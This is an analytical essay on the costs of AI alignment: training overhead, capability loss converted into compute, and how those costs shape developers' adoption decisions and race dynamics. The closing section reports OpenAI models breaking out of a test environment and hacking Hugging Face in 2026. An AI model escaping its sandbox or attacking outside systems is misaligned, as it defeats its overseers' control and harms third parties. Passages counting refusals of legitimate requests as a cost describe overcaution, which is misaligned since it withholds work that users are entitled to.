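### Changes to pretraining

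A developer can also build safety into pretraining by removing dangerous text or adding helpful text. The overhead is often a small percentage, but of a much larger training cost.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They report that filtering took less than 1% of total training compute and that they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material.

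The filter used little compute because it worked in stages. O'Brien and colleagues first searched for suspicious terms, then ran their classifier only on the documents this search flagged. At two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it, a 400-million-parameter classifier that read every document would use 2 × 0.4 / (6 × 6.9), or about 1.9%, of the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same text. For a model ten times larger, the same filtering would be a tenth as large a share of training compute.

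Filtering removes a capability on purpose. A general benchmark may show no loss even if the model has become less useful to a biologist with a legitimate question, so an estimate of the tax should include tests on topics close to the removed subject.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data and added new text, including rewritten versions of harmful web pages and examples of refusals. The share of attacks that succeeded against their 1.7-billion-parameter models fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, and they report no loss on general tasks.

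Writing synthetic text can take more compute than training on it. If a model with G parameters writes the text and a model with N parameters trains on it, writing takes about 2G / 6N, or G / 3N, times as much compute as training. If the model writing the text had, for example, 8 billion parameters, writing text for a 1.7-billion-parameter model would take about 1.6 times as much compute as training on it.

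The same calculation applies to the synthetic text that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining, which made up 1% of the data. If a 70-billion-parameter model had written that text, generating it would have taken compute equal to about 3.4% of the main run, bringing the total overhead to about 4.4%. A developer could reuse the text for later models, though, and so spread the compute for generating it across them.

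### Why the denominator matters

Readers can't interpret a percentage overhead without knowing what it is a percentage of. If a training stage uses a share s of total compute, and a safety method adds a fraction o to that stage, the total rises by s × o. For example, a 50% overhead on a stage that uses 1% of total compute adds 0.5% to the total. In InstructGPT, mixing in pretraining text probably multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning several times, but the run still used only 1.6% as much compute as pretraining.

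Post-training's share of training compute has grown since then, at least for reasoning models. Figures from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, allow a rough calculation. Its technical report for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) lists 5,000 GPU hours of post-training out of 2.788 million in total. The 2025 *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3's pretrained version, gives 147,000 GPU hours for the additional training, including that of an experimental predecessor. For DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), the company reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. xAI announced in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale".

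| Model | Post-training's approximate share of total compute | Effect of a 50% overhead on all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | more than 9% | more than 4.5% |
| Grok 4 | about half, if "scale" means equal compute | about 25% |

These are the companies' own figures. DeepSeek's total for V3 leaves out earlier research and experiments, and xAI's wording is too vague to calculate a precise share. Even so, the range is wide enough to show that a safety method that slowed all of post-training could add little to the total training cost of a 2024 chat model but much more to that of a reasoning model. Most safety methods affect only part of post-training. If a method adds 50% to only a tenth of that stage, each figure in the last column falls to a tenth of its value.

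Coalson and Hong's claim of negligible overhead depends on what their training is compared with. They compare it with "typical several-trillion-token SFT" and cite the technical report for Qwen2.5. But that report describes 18 trillion tokens of pretraining and just over a million examples of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Their 97,000 examples are negligible compared with the pretraining but equal nearly a tenth of the fine-tuning set.

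The right denominator also depends on who pays. Bach and colleagues' 51% overhead would add very little to the training budget of the company that pretrained the model. For a hospital or law firm that downloads an open model and only fine-tunes it, fine-tuning is the entire training cost, so the overhead is about half. A small percentage can also be a large sum; for example, 0.5% of a $100 million training budget is $500,000.

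### Joint costs

Alignment's share of training cost often cannot be stated as a percentage, because the same run trains both capability and safety. *SAVeR²* mixes harmful prompts with mathematics and coding problems, and the last stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 rewarded both sound reasoning and helpful, harmless answers. Training for the two goals uses the same generated answers, the same hardware and much of the same engineering.

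Suppose a developer could reach a given level of capability with a run of 15 units and a given level of safety with a separate run of 8. One combined run reaches both levels for 20 units. There are three simple ways to charge safety for it:

| Rule | Charge to safety | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| All of the run | 20 | The developer would not have run the stage at all without safety |
| None of the run | 0 | The capability-only run would have cost just as much |
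| Only the increment | 5 | The developer would have trained for capability anyway |

The increment is the best choice for most decisions about whether to add safety training, because it counts only what the developer could save by leaving that training out. However, the increments for safety and capability do not add up to the total cost. Capability adds 20 − 8 = 12 units to a safety-only run, which together with safety's 5 makes 17 and leaves 3 units that belong to neither goal alone. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the full 20 units by averaging each goal's cost when it comes first and when it comes second. It assigns 6.5 units to safety and 13.5 to capability. This is a reasonable convention for sharing a budget, but no experiment could show that it gives the true cost of each goal.

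The increment also depends on holding the results fixed. If the developer has only 15 units of compute and adds a safety method without extending the run, training overhead is zero but the model is less capable. A paper could truthfully report no extra compute in that case, and readers would need benchmark scores to see the loss in capability.

Measuring the increment requires a baseline model trained in the same way but without the safety component. For fine-tuning, the baseline is cheap; one more supervised run in Han and colleagues' experiments would have cost a few dollars. If the safety component is introduced at the start of pretraining, the baseline requires a second full pretraining run. In Tice and colleagues' study, the unaligned baseline took roughly 100 times as much compute as training on the added documents. Developers have little reason to pay for a baseline the size of a leading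 commercial model if they will never sell it, so the evidence comes mainly from small models, usually with one run with the safety component and one without.

Developers can reduce the cost of training a twin model by starting the intervention late, so that the two versions share most of pretraining. Tice and colleagues did this with the versions they trained on the new documents late.

Removable parameters can also avoid the need for a second training run. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trains a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in a dedicated set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. One run produces a version with the knowledge and a version without it. Comparing them measures the effect of the deletion, but both versions went through the special training, so measuring any general capability loss it caused would require a comparable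 model trained normally.

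## Converting capability loss into training compute

Training overhead is measured in compute, hours or money, while capability loss is measured in points on a test, so a developer can't simply add them. One way to put them in the same unit is to estimate how much extra training compute would restore the lost points. This amount is called the compute-equivalent loss. The main reason to still report overhead and capability loss separately is that the conversion doesn't always work.

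### Whether the two costs are really one

A commenter on Hubinger's 2020 overview questioned whether extra training and lost performance should be separate categories. The commenter thought more training would keep improving performance under any of Hubinger's 11 proposals, however much the developer had already done. A flaw in an alignment method would then only make training less efficient. The developer could accept a weaker model or pay to train it further, so it would hardly matter which category the flaw was put in. The commenter allowed that two categories would make sense if models needed a fixed amount of training and gained nothing from more, but doubted that this was usual.

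One reply was that performance eventually levels off in most training runs, as the playing strength of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, did, and that further progress then requires a better algorithm. The counter-reply was that this is true of a single model but not of a family of models, since GPT-3 cost more to train than GPT-2 and performed better. Both points are correct. A developer may gain little from training a finished model for longer but a lot from making the next one bigger.

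Christiano came close to the commenter's view in his response to Kokotajlo's post on competitiveness. He thought developers could usually trade cost against performance continuously, so he preferred a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead". He noted that even with nuclear weapons, one could ask how much more an equally destructive conventional bombing campaign would cost. He added that the measure works best for steps of about 10%, because spending a thousand times more on a technology is rarely an option and the results of doing so are hard to imagine.

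Kokotajlo answered that AI was likely enough to be an exception that the categories should stay separate. He also argued that the exchange rate depends on the situation. If AI systems gradually took over the economy, a system twice as intelligent might be worth as much as one at a quarter of the price. In a struggle between powerful factions, doubling intelligence might be worth as much as cutting the price to one hundredth. A developer deciding whether to restore lost points needs to know both what the performance is worth to its user, which Kokotajlo's figures address, and how much compute it takes to produce, which a compute-equivalent loss measures.

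Research on reinforcement learning has since given the reply about flattening more support. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* gives the S-shaped curve that several researchers have fitted to scores during training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute used so far and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a case in which one run improves faster than another but levels off at a lower ceiling. An alignment method could also speed up improvement while lowering the ceiling. In an invented example, both methods start from a score of 20 with B = 1. The ordinary method has a ceiling of 80 and a C_mid of 100, while the aligned method has a ceiling of 75 and a C_mid of 50.

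| Compute used by each method | Ordinary score | Aligned score | Compute the aligned method needs to match the ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 6,000 |
| 1,500 | 76.3 | 73.2 | No amount is enough |

At 100 units, the tax is negative. At 1,000 units, recovering about two points takes six times the compute. At 1,500 units, the three-point loss is permanent unless the developer changes the method.

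The commenter's objection can still hold over a limited range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears late, beyond the reach of most developers with limited compute. Before that point, a simpler rule in which the score rises with the logarithm of compute fits about as well. Predictions from both rules were highly reliable for mathematics and average scores up to twice the compute used for fitting, but less reliable for coding and planning. Converting a small loss into compute is therefore reasonable in the middle of the curve, at least for mathematics.

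### Deriving the conversion

For pretraining, the usual starting point is the model's error in predicting text. Researchers call this error "loss", which is a different thing from capability loss. Some of the error is irreducible, because nobody could predict every next word. Let E be the reducible part, and suppose it falls as a power of compute:

E = k · C^(−a)

The exponent a measures how quickly extra compute helps, and k is a constant. Now suppose alignment multiplies the reducible error by r at every level of compute. If the baseline used C₀, the aligned model needs C₁ to reach the same error:

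r · k · C₁^(−a) = k · C₀^(−a)

C₁ / C₀ = r^(1/a)

With a = 0.05, the power 1/a is 20, so undoing a 1% rise in reducible error takes 1.01^20, or about 1.22, times the compute. The table shows how strongly this multiplier depends on the exponent. All the exponents are illustrative, not measured from a particular model.

| Exponent a | Extra compute to undo a 1% rise | Extra compute to undo a 5% rise |
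|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 39% | 409% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 165% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 63% |

Confusing total error with reducible error can distort the result even more. Suppose the total is 2.0, of which 0.5 is reducible, and alignment raises the total by 1% to 2.02. The reducible part then rises by 4%, from 0.50 to 0.52. With a = 0.05, undoing that increase takes 119% more compute, but a developer who treats all the error as reducible would estimate only 22%.

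Benchmark scores need a different formula. If a score rises by g points each time compute doubles, a loss of d points is worth d/g doublings, so

C₁ / C₀ = 2^(d/g)

If, again for illustration, each doubling of training compute adds five points to the score, a two-point loss equals 2^0.4 times the compute, or about 32% more. Noise in the score carries over into the conversion. If the two-point loss has a standard error of one point, a range of two standard errors either way runs from no loss to a four-point loss, or from no extra compute to about 74% more.

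### Measured compute-equivalent losses

Few researchers have measured the exchange rate directly. Shilov and colleagues did so for the removable parameters described earlier. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They also trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a power law relating compute to error on each of three groups of articles. They used these fits to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the altered model's error.

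They also tested two data filters. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed for the same result.

| Articles tested | Removable parameters | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |
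| Fields close to biology | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |

A 38% penalty means that the altered model performs only as well as an ordinary model trained with 62% of the compute. If the ratio between the two models' errors stays the same as compute increases, making up the lost capability takes 1/0.62 times as much compute, or 61% more. On the same assumption, the strict filter's 67% penalty requires about three times the compute, and a 5% penalty requires about 5% more.

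The filters' penalties on general knowledge were negative because Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so removing some articles left more training for the others. The biology figures are less precise than they look. The 99% figure corresponds to an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute, but the smallest model the team trained used about 2% as much as the largest, so the figure extends the fitted curve beyond its data. The general-knowledge figure falls within the data, although Shilov and colleagues give it as 5% in their detailed analysis and 6% in their introduction.

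Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a similar method on larger models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to prevent models from learning medicine, either by discarding whole documents about medicine or by hiding only the medical words and phrases within documents. For the largest models, an ordinary model needed about one thirtieth of the compute to match the document-filtered model's error on medical text, and less than one seven-thousandth to match the error of the model trained with medical words hidden. Multiple-choice scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

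The 7,000-fold figure measures how well the filtering worked, because the developer wanted the model to be bad at medicine. Only the small loss in biology belongs in the alignment tax. The experiment also tests the derivation's assumption that alignment multiplies error by the same factor at every scale. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown on medical text grew with compute, which they interpret as a smaller exponent for the filtered models.

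When the exponents differ, the two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose an ordinary model's error is C^(−0.05) and a filtered model's is C^(−0.04), where C is training compute, so their errors are equal at one unit. At a million units, the ordinary model could match the filtered one with a sixteenth of the compute, while the filtered model would need 32 times its compute to match the ordinary one. In such cases, a percentage measured on a small model can't be applied directly to a large one.

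### Where the conversion fails

On a saturated benchmark, almost every model scores near the maximum and extra compute hardly changes the result. If doubling compute adds only a quarter of a point, a two-point loss converts to 256 times the compute. At that rate, one question on a 500-question test corresponds to 74% more compute, so the conversion mostly magnifies noise. Scores near the bottom of the scale have a similar problem. Rathi and Radford's filtered models all scored near chance on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, even though the slowdowns measured from prediction error differed by a factor of more than 200.

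More compute may also fail to remove refusals. A model that refuses one question in ten cannot score above 90%, however accurate its answers are. If the baseline answers everything and scores 80%, the refusing model must score 88.9% on the questions it answers to match it. At five points per doubling, that takes about 3.4 times the compute, which would be very wasteful if some new training examples could correct the refusals. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike also counts refusals of legitimate requests as a performance tax, and notes that comparisons of general preference can miss them.

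Capability losses that are uneven across subjects don't have a single compute equivalent. Shilov and colleagues' altered model needed about 5% more compute to recover its general knowledge and 61% more to recover its knowledge of fields close to biology. A developer who wanted to recover both would have to use 61% more, and the model would end up with better general knowledge than the baseline. Adding the average of the two percentages would restore neither to exactly its old level.

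A targeted repair can take much less compute than general scaling. OpenAI recovered specific skills with a small fraction of the pretraining compute by mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. The compute-equivalent loss is the compute needed to restore a score by doing more of the same training, so it works better as an upper estimate when another repair would take less.

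Finally, a company that has already committed all its chips to a training run can't add 32% more compute, even if it knows that this would restore the score. It could take the compute from another project or train for longer, in which case the capability loss becomes a schedule delay. Otherwise the finished model keeps the loss, and a comparison with a compute-matched baseline describes the company's position better than a hypothetical larger run.

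### Paying for quality when the model is used

Leike's alternative, described earlier, measures capability loss by the extra compute needed each time the model is used. If an operator generates n answers instead of one on a share f of tasks, the extra compute is f × (n − 1). A reader of Leike's post used this formula to correct his figure for four answers on a tenth of tasks from 40% to 30%.

The extra answers only help if the operator can recognise the better one. Suppose a baseline solves 80% of tasks and the aligned model solves 70%. If a reliable checker identifies the failures, and each second attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, retrying about 14% of all tasks is enough to bring the aligned model back to 80%. Leike's tax is then 14%, plus whatever compute the checker uses. If the model has completely lost the skill needed for the tasks it fails, or refuses a request every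 time, no amount of compute at the time of use will close the gap.

Extra training uses compute once, while extra answers add compute to every use, so which takes less compute overall depends on how much people use the model. By the earlier approximations, training takes six operations per parameter for each token and running the model takes two. For a model trained on D tokens, adding 32% more training tokens therefore takes as much compute as adding 30% to the compute for processing 3.2 × D tokens in use. If the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, extra answers take less compute until customers have used about 32 trillion tokens.

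That comparison keeps the model the same size. Developers often increase a model's size and training data together, in which case 32% more compute means about 15% more parameters and 15% more data. The larger model needs about 15% more compute per token to run, so making up a capability loss with more training can also increase the compute needed to use the model.

### Theories of the trade-off

A theory of the tax might predict the exchange rate without a series of training runs. Young's theory comes closest to a formula. As explained earlier, its tax rate, τ = cos²α, depends on the angle α between the safety and capability directions, and training can move the representation by at most B. The greatest safety gain ΔS for a given capability change ΔC is

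ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

The table works this out for B = 1.

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Largest possible safety gain | Capability change at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 |

The safest model is more capable than the original at 60 degrees and less capable at 120 degrees, although the tax rate is the same in both cases.

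The curve also implies that safety rises more slowly as more capability is given up. At 120 degrees, giving up the first quarter unit of capability raises the safety gain from 0.87 to 0.96, while giving up a second quarter raises it only to 1. In Young's account, the model averaging that Lin and colleagues tested follows a straight line inside this curve, so it gives a good trade-off but not the best one.

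Young then divides the tax rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d)

The width of the model, d, is the number of values in its internal representation at a given layer. R(d) arises because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to overlap slightly. If the directions are random, m unrelated capabilities contribute about m/d to the tax rate. A hundred of them would contribute 0.1 at a width of 1,000 and 0.025 at a width of 4,000. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width, this contribution doesn't shrink.

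The other part, τ₀, stays the same at any width because it comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may depend on the same understanding of readers as manipulation does. The proposed test measures the overlap for each capability in models of different widths. An overlap that keeps falling as width increases is probably due to crowding, while one that levels off above zero probably comes from the task.

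The result connects the tax to compute only indirectly, through model size. At a fixed number of layers, doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters. If the training data grow in proportion to the parameters, compute rises about 16-fold. Halving the crowding part of the tax would therefore take far too much compute to justify on its own, but a developer who was already building a wider model would get the reduction without extra compute.

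B limits how far training can move the model's representation, and Young derives it from the KL penalty described earlier. It isn't a compute budget either, because two training methods could move the model equally far while using very different amounts of compute. A developer could also increase B by weakening the penalty, without using more compute. So the formula describes capability loss at a given amount of change and leaves out training overhead.

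Young's results have other limits besides the assumption of straight-line directions. They apply only to small changes, since large ones could rotate the directions. They describe average behaviour across ordinary prompts, so they don't cover attackers who search for the worst case. The theory also takes the safety direction as given. If researchers choose a direction that captures polite refusals but misses a more serious danger, the calculated tax could be low for a model that isn't safe.

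Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, start from the opposite end. Their model is already aligned, and the developer wants to fine-tune it for a new task without losing safety. In the first of their two cases, the developer mixes in safety examples and minimises

(error on the new task) + λ × (error on the safety examples)

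where λ sets the weight of safety. A larger λ reduces the limit on how much safety the model can lose, and so do safety examples that resemble those used in the original alignment. The capability gap, meaning how far the model falls short of the best possible performance on the new task, is at most

λ × Σ P(x) · D( safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x )

The sum covers only prompts that appear in both datasets. P(x) is how often prompt x occurs in the safety data, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of answer. For example, the limit is 0.05 if 5% of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, the average divergence on those prompts is 2, and λ is 0.5. If no prompt appears in both datasets, the limit is zero, and the model can in principle learn the task perfectly at any λ.

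In the second case, the developer uses no safety examples and keeps the model's parameters within a fixed distance of the aligned version's. This distance plays much the same role as Young's B, but it applies to parameters rather than internal representations. The amount of safety the model can lose depends on this distance and on how sharply the safety error changes near the aligned version.

Chen and colleagues tested both cases on Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning on code, which shared few prompts with the alignment data, left the smallest capability gap. Keeping the parameters close to their aligned values preserved alignment but limited improvement on the task. These results agree with the theory, but the "safety" data came from Orca, a general instruction dataset that includes summarisation and reasoning. The experiment therefore measured how well the model retained its earlier instruction training,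 and gives little direct evidence about how it responds to harmful requests.

The theorems also give only upper limits on the loss, so they don't prove that any loss has to occur. And they assume the developer has already found the best solution to each training problem, so compute doesn't appear in them. Neither theory yet gives the number of operations needed to recover a lost point.

Difficulty finding that solution may account for part of the trade-off that researchers observe. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor training settings often cause the loss of safety, even when it seems to come from an inherent conflict. Choosing better values for the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps reduced the share of unsafe responses, which was initially 16%. A developer who finds such settings by trial and error spends compute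 and staff time on the search, which is another way of exchanging training overhead for a better model. The amount spent depends on the number of runs needed, which no scaling curve can predict.

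## How each cost affects a developer's decision to adopt

A compute-equivalent loss expresses capability loss and training overhead in the same unit, but a company deciding whether to adopt an alignment method also needs to compare those costs with what the method is worth to it. Companies make that comparison in money, and two that measure the same drop in scores can reach different decisions.

### The adoption rule

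A developer that considers only its own finances should adopt an alignment method if

G > O + L + D

G is what alignment earns or saves through sales to customers who trust the model more, incidents prevented, and fines or lawsuits avoided. O is the training overhead, L is the income lost because the finished model is less capable, and D is the cost of releasing it later.

A developer pays most of O once per model, regardless of how many people use it. L lasts as long as the model is on sale and grows with sales. The invented figures below describe two companies that would each lose 3% of their sales. In both cases, alignment also delays the new model's release by a month, and that model would have raised sales by 10%.

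| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $5 billion | $10 million |
| Training overhead (O) | $20 million | $5 million |
| Sales lost in a year (L) | $150 million | $0.3 million |
| Cost of a month's delay (D) | $42 million | $0.08 million |
| Total | $212 million | $5.4 million |
| Total as a share of yearly sales | 4% | 54% |

The large developer's capability loss is more than seven times its overhead, so it should look for a method that preserves scores even if training takes much more compute. The small developer's overhead is about 17 times its capability loss, so it would do better with a cheap method that loses a few points, or a model that someone else has already aligned. With a $20 million overhead and a 3% loss, the two costs are equal at yearly sales of about $667 million.

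Lost sales overstate L, because the company no longer pays to serve the customers who leave. If half of each sale is profit, the large developer loses $75 million a year instead of $150 million, still nearly four times its overhead.

The 3% is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because a three-point fall on a benchmark doesn't mean 3% fewer sales. Most customers would never notice a lower score in competition mathematics, but a small rise in refusals could drive away a hospital whose staff ask about drug overdoses every day. If the measured tax is negative and customers value the gain, L is also negative, and the extra sales help pay for the overhead.

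L also has a ceiling when more training can restore the lost capability. If that training would cost another $40 million, the large developer should pay for it rather than lose $150 million a year, while the small developer should accept the loss. The same drop in scores would then count as training overhead for the large developer and capability loss for the small one.

G is also uncertain, and a developer may count only part of it. Suppose alignment training lowers the yearly chance of an incident that does $4 billion of damage from 10% to 4%. The expected saving is $240 million, which exceeds the large developer's total cost of $212 million. But if half of the damage falls on people who can't recover it from the company, the developer counts only $120 million and rejects the method. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private companies have less reason to invest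 in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the potential harms fall on third parties.

### Capability loss in a competitive market

Competition makes L larger because customers can switch to another company. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike considers companies with equally capable pretrained models. If one company's alignment training makes its model worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to move to a competitor. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, especially for models accessed through an API, because customers can switch between them easily.

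That 10% is extra computation when the model is used, and Leike treats it as a 10% difference in expense. The price could rise by less. If computation makes up 40% of what a customer pays, 10% more computation raises the price by 4%. A company with a better pretrained model could also absorb some loss.

Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator OpenAI launched in 2022 with conservative safeguards that also blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, which would have attracted users whatever its safeguards. To isolate the effect of the safeguards, OpenAI would have had to offer similar customers versions of DALL·E 2 that differed only in their safeguards,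 at the same price.

A developer may not have to accept the loss on every task. The EA Forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests reserving expensive, specialised AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If an agent uses 11 times the normal compute on 1% of tasks, average compute rises by only 10%. This depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, and any that are missed get no protection. The increase would also be uneven across customers. A security company whose work is mainly risky tasks would face close to 11 times the normal cost and might well switch to another provider.

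For AI systems that do alignment research, however, Leike concludes that a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on the amount of work. Such a system doesn't have to win customers, so its developer only needs to be able to afford the whole project. Leike's example assumes that the computation for aligning each new model would ordinarily cost 1% as much as developing the model, so a 1,000% tax would add another 10%, for a total of 11%. A hundredfold tax would roughly double the cost of each model. That is easier to justify for research that has to succeed only once, where the budget only has to cover the total cost.

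He cautions that the costs compound if each generation of models has a higher tax than the last. He adds that delay still matters a great deal in this setting, because if alignment research falls behind capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be very difficult to coordinate.

### What race models add

The adoption rule treats L and D as fixed amounts, but both depend on what competitors do. Race models calculate all participants' choices together by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice.

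*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. More safety can therefore make a team lose the race, but it requires no extra spending, so the model includes capability loss and schedule delay but not training overhead.

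The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At zero they don't mind who wins, and at one a competitor's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when

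s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than one. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues don't vary the price of safety, but their model extends easily. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by t units instead of one, the formula becomes

s = μ / (t × e × n)

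Halving t doubles the safety that each team chooses, up to the maximum. With five teams, the risk falls from 80% to 60%, and with two teams, it falls from 50% to zero. In this model, cutting capability loss or delay makes everyone safer without any agreement between competitors. Cutting training overhead has no effect unless the team puts the savings into safety or the overhead was using compute that the team needed for capability.

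The model also produces an odd result about information. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the published formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here because a leader that sees a close competitor cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Later models differ on how far this effect goes. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), in its literature review, reports that revealing capabilities reduced risk in a 2022 model, except in highly competitive races where cutting corners almost guaranteed a win.

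A developer's position in the race matters too. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, analyse states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and close in capability, the state that is behind gambles on the unsafe technology. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option if they had fallen behind. A company has shareholders, lawyers and regulators to consider, so the experiment can't show how often a real developer would do this. But it suggests that a close competitor may reject an alignment tax that the leader would readily accept.

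*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides a model for estimating the cost of schedule delay, in which three laboratories race for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a competitor by about 1.08. If the three laboratories are level and one falls a month behind, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33.3% to 31.7%. For a hypothetical prize of $100 billion, that month costs the laboratory $1.6 billion in expected value, far more than the overheads in the example above.

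Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risks of catastrophe. With N laboratories, the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ sets how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3 percentage points of hazard per month. Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, nobody loses ground, and the laboratories accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

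Gan set κ to make the laboratories put half their compute into capability research, so the 8.3-point requirement isn't evidence of how strongly real companies feel about being first. The model also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. When he assumes 25% instead, the requirement falls to 1.7 points, still nearly seven times the requirement under a common rule.

Competition doesn't always lead to racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking companies that can speed up or pause at any time and watch each other's progress. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. From a level start, keeping pace with safety research is at least as good for both as racing forever if

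λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

λ is the effective yearly risk from racing, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full racing speed, and α − β is how fast both companies' profits would grow if they raced. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the companies should prefer restraint once the risk reaches 10% a year.

Each company must also resist pulling ahead on its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and restraint is the only one when risk is high. At intermediate risk, either can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a company can build a larger lead before its competitor can respond. This conflicts with the result about information in *Racing to the Precipice*, but teams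 in that model choose their level of safety only once and can't react to what they see. Frontier developers release models every few months, so the model with repeated choices is probably closer to their situation.

These models treat the safety tax as stable, but it may change as AI becomes more capable. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) defines the tax as the ratio of total spending on safety to total spending on capability, and lets it vary with capability. Some problems need little further spending once someone finds a solution, as with error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because each advance creates new ways to attack. Many problems combine the two, so the tax peaks and then falls to a lower permanent level.

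For a group of companies trying to keep up their safety spending, the height of the tax's peak probably matters most, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and left the argument for this to a follow-up post, "AI safety tax dynamics". If he is right, a developer that pays the tax comfortably today may still refuse to pay it at the peak, when the danger is greatest. His curves illustrate possibilities and are not fitted to data, so they don't estimate how high the peak would be.

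### The pauses and policy changes of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested these arguments. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause in August, OpenAI said it was doing so to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

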